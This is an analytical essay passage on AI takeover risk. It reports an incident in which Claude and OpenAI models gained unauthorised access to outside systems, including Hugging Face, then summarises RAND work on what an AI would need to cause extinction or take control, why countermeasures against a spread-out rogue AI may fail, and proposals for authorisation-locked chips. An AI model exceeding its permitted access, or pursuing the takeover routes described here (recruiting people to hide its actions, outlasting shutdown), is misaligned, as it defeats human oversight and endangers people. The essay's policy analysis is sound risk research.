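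Anthropic also responded by reviewing its own tests, and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a contractor mistakenly gave them internet access. In Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response. It would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models. But in August an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), acknowledged that no bill on the subject had yet led to real accountability.

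The bill also shows how a response can fail to cover the problem it is meant to address. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident, developers would have to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the draft.

This episode supports the optimists in one respect, because people survived a dangerous failure and companies changed what they were doing at considerable cost. But the full response came nearly two months after the first signs, which is less reassuring. The models also made little effort to hide from people, so the incident is weak evidence about how soon anyone would notice an AI that tried to.

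### How hard would extinction be?

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate.

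The researchers concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it couldn't happen by accident. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but a deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

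There are so many people that humanity, like a widely copied AI, would be hard to eliminate. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the population would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An AI would have to eliminate nearly all of those survivors after the society that supplied its power and spare parts had collapsed.

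According to the study, the AI would therefore need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would need people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to support it.

### Disempowerment needs less than extinction

An AI seeking lasting control could do without the first and last of these, since it wouldn't need to want anyone dead and could keep people at work. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, governed nearly 300 million people in India with the help of many more Indian clerks, police and soldiers. Most people stayed alive and at work but had little say in how the country was run.

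Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that RAND set the threshold in the wrong place. An AI wouldn't need to be able to kill everyone at the start, because once it had control it could use people against one another and take as long as it liked. The paper concludes that loss of control is the event to prevent. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the difficulty of extinction as evidence that people would win. But the argument doesn't show that control would be easy to get or keep, and an AI in control might have no reason to kill anyone.

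RAND's findings therefore support a fairly narrow form of the handicap argument. Humanity's numbers and its spread across the planet are a large advantage if people only need to survive to win, but a much smaller one if they also need to remain in charge, because people can lose control of their governments and companies without anyone having to find them all.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

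Vermeer (2025) also examined the human side of the contest in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. The paper assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile one.

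Vermeer found that none of the options was likely to be reliable or effective. The explosions could cripple power grids and look like the start of a nuclear war. The internet has too many routes and owners to shut down completely, and losing much of it would disrupt essential services. The hunting programs are speculative and might get out of control. He concluded that governments should plan together and, above all, prevent the situation from arising.

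The paper deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so it isn't evidence that people couldn't contain an AI before it spread. But it does show that part of humanity's lead may be unusable against an AI that has spread. A weapon that disables every computer also disables the ones people need to fight back, and an AI with shielded machines or stored copies might recover first.

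People would also have to know what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate and it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so widely. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance.

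A different kind of off switch could make the victory conditions more favourable to people. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. At present, people have to find and switch off every machine a rogue AI uses. With these chips, the AI would stop unless it kept getting permission, so the AI would have to succeed every time. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need much better protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build it into all of the most advanced chips.
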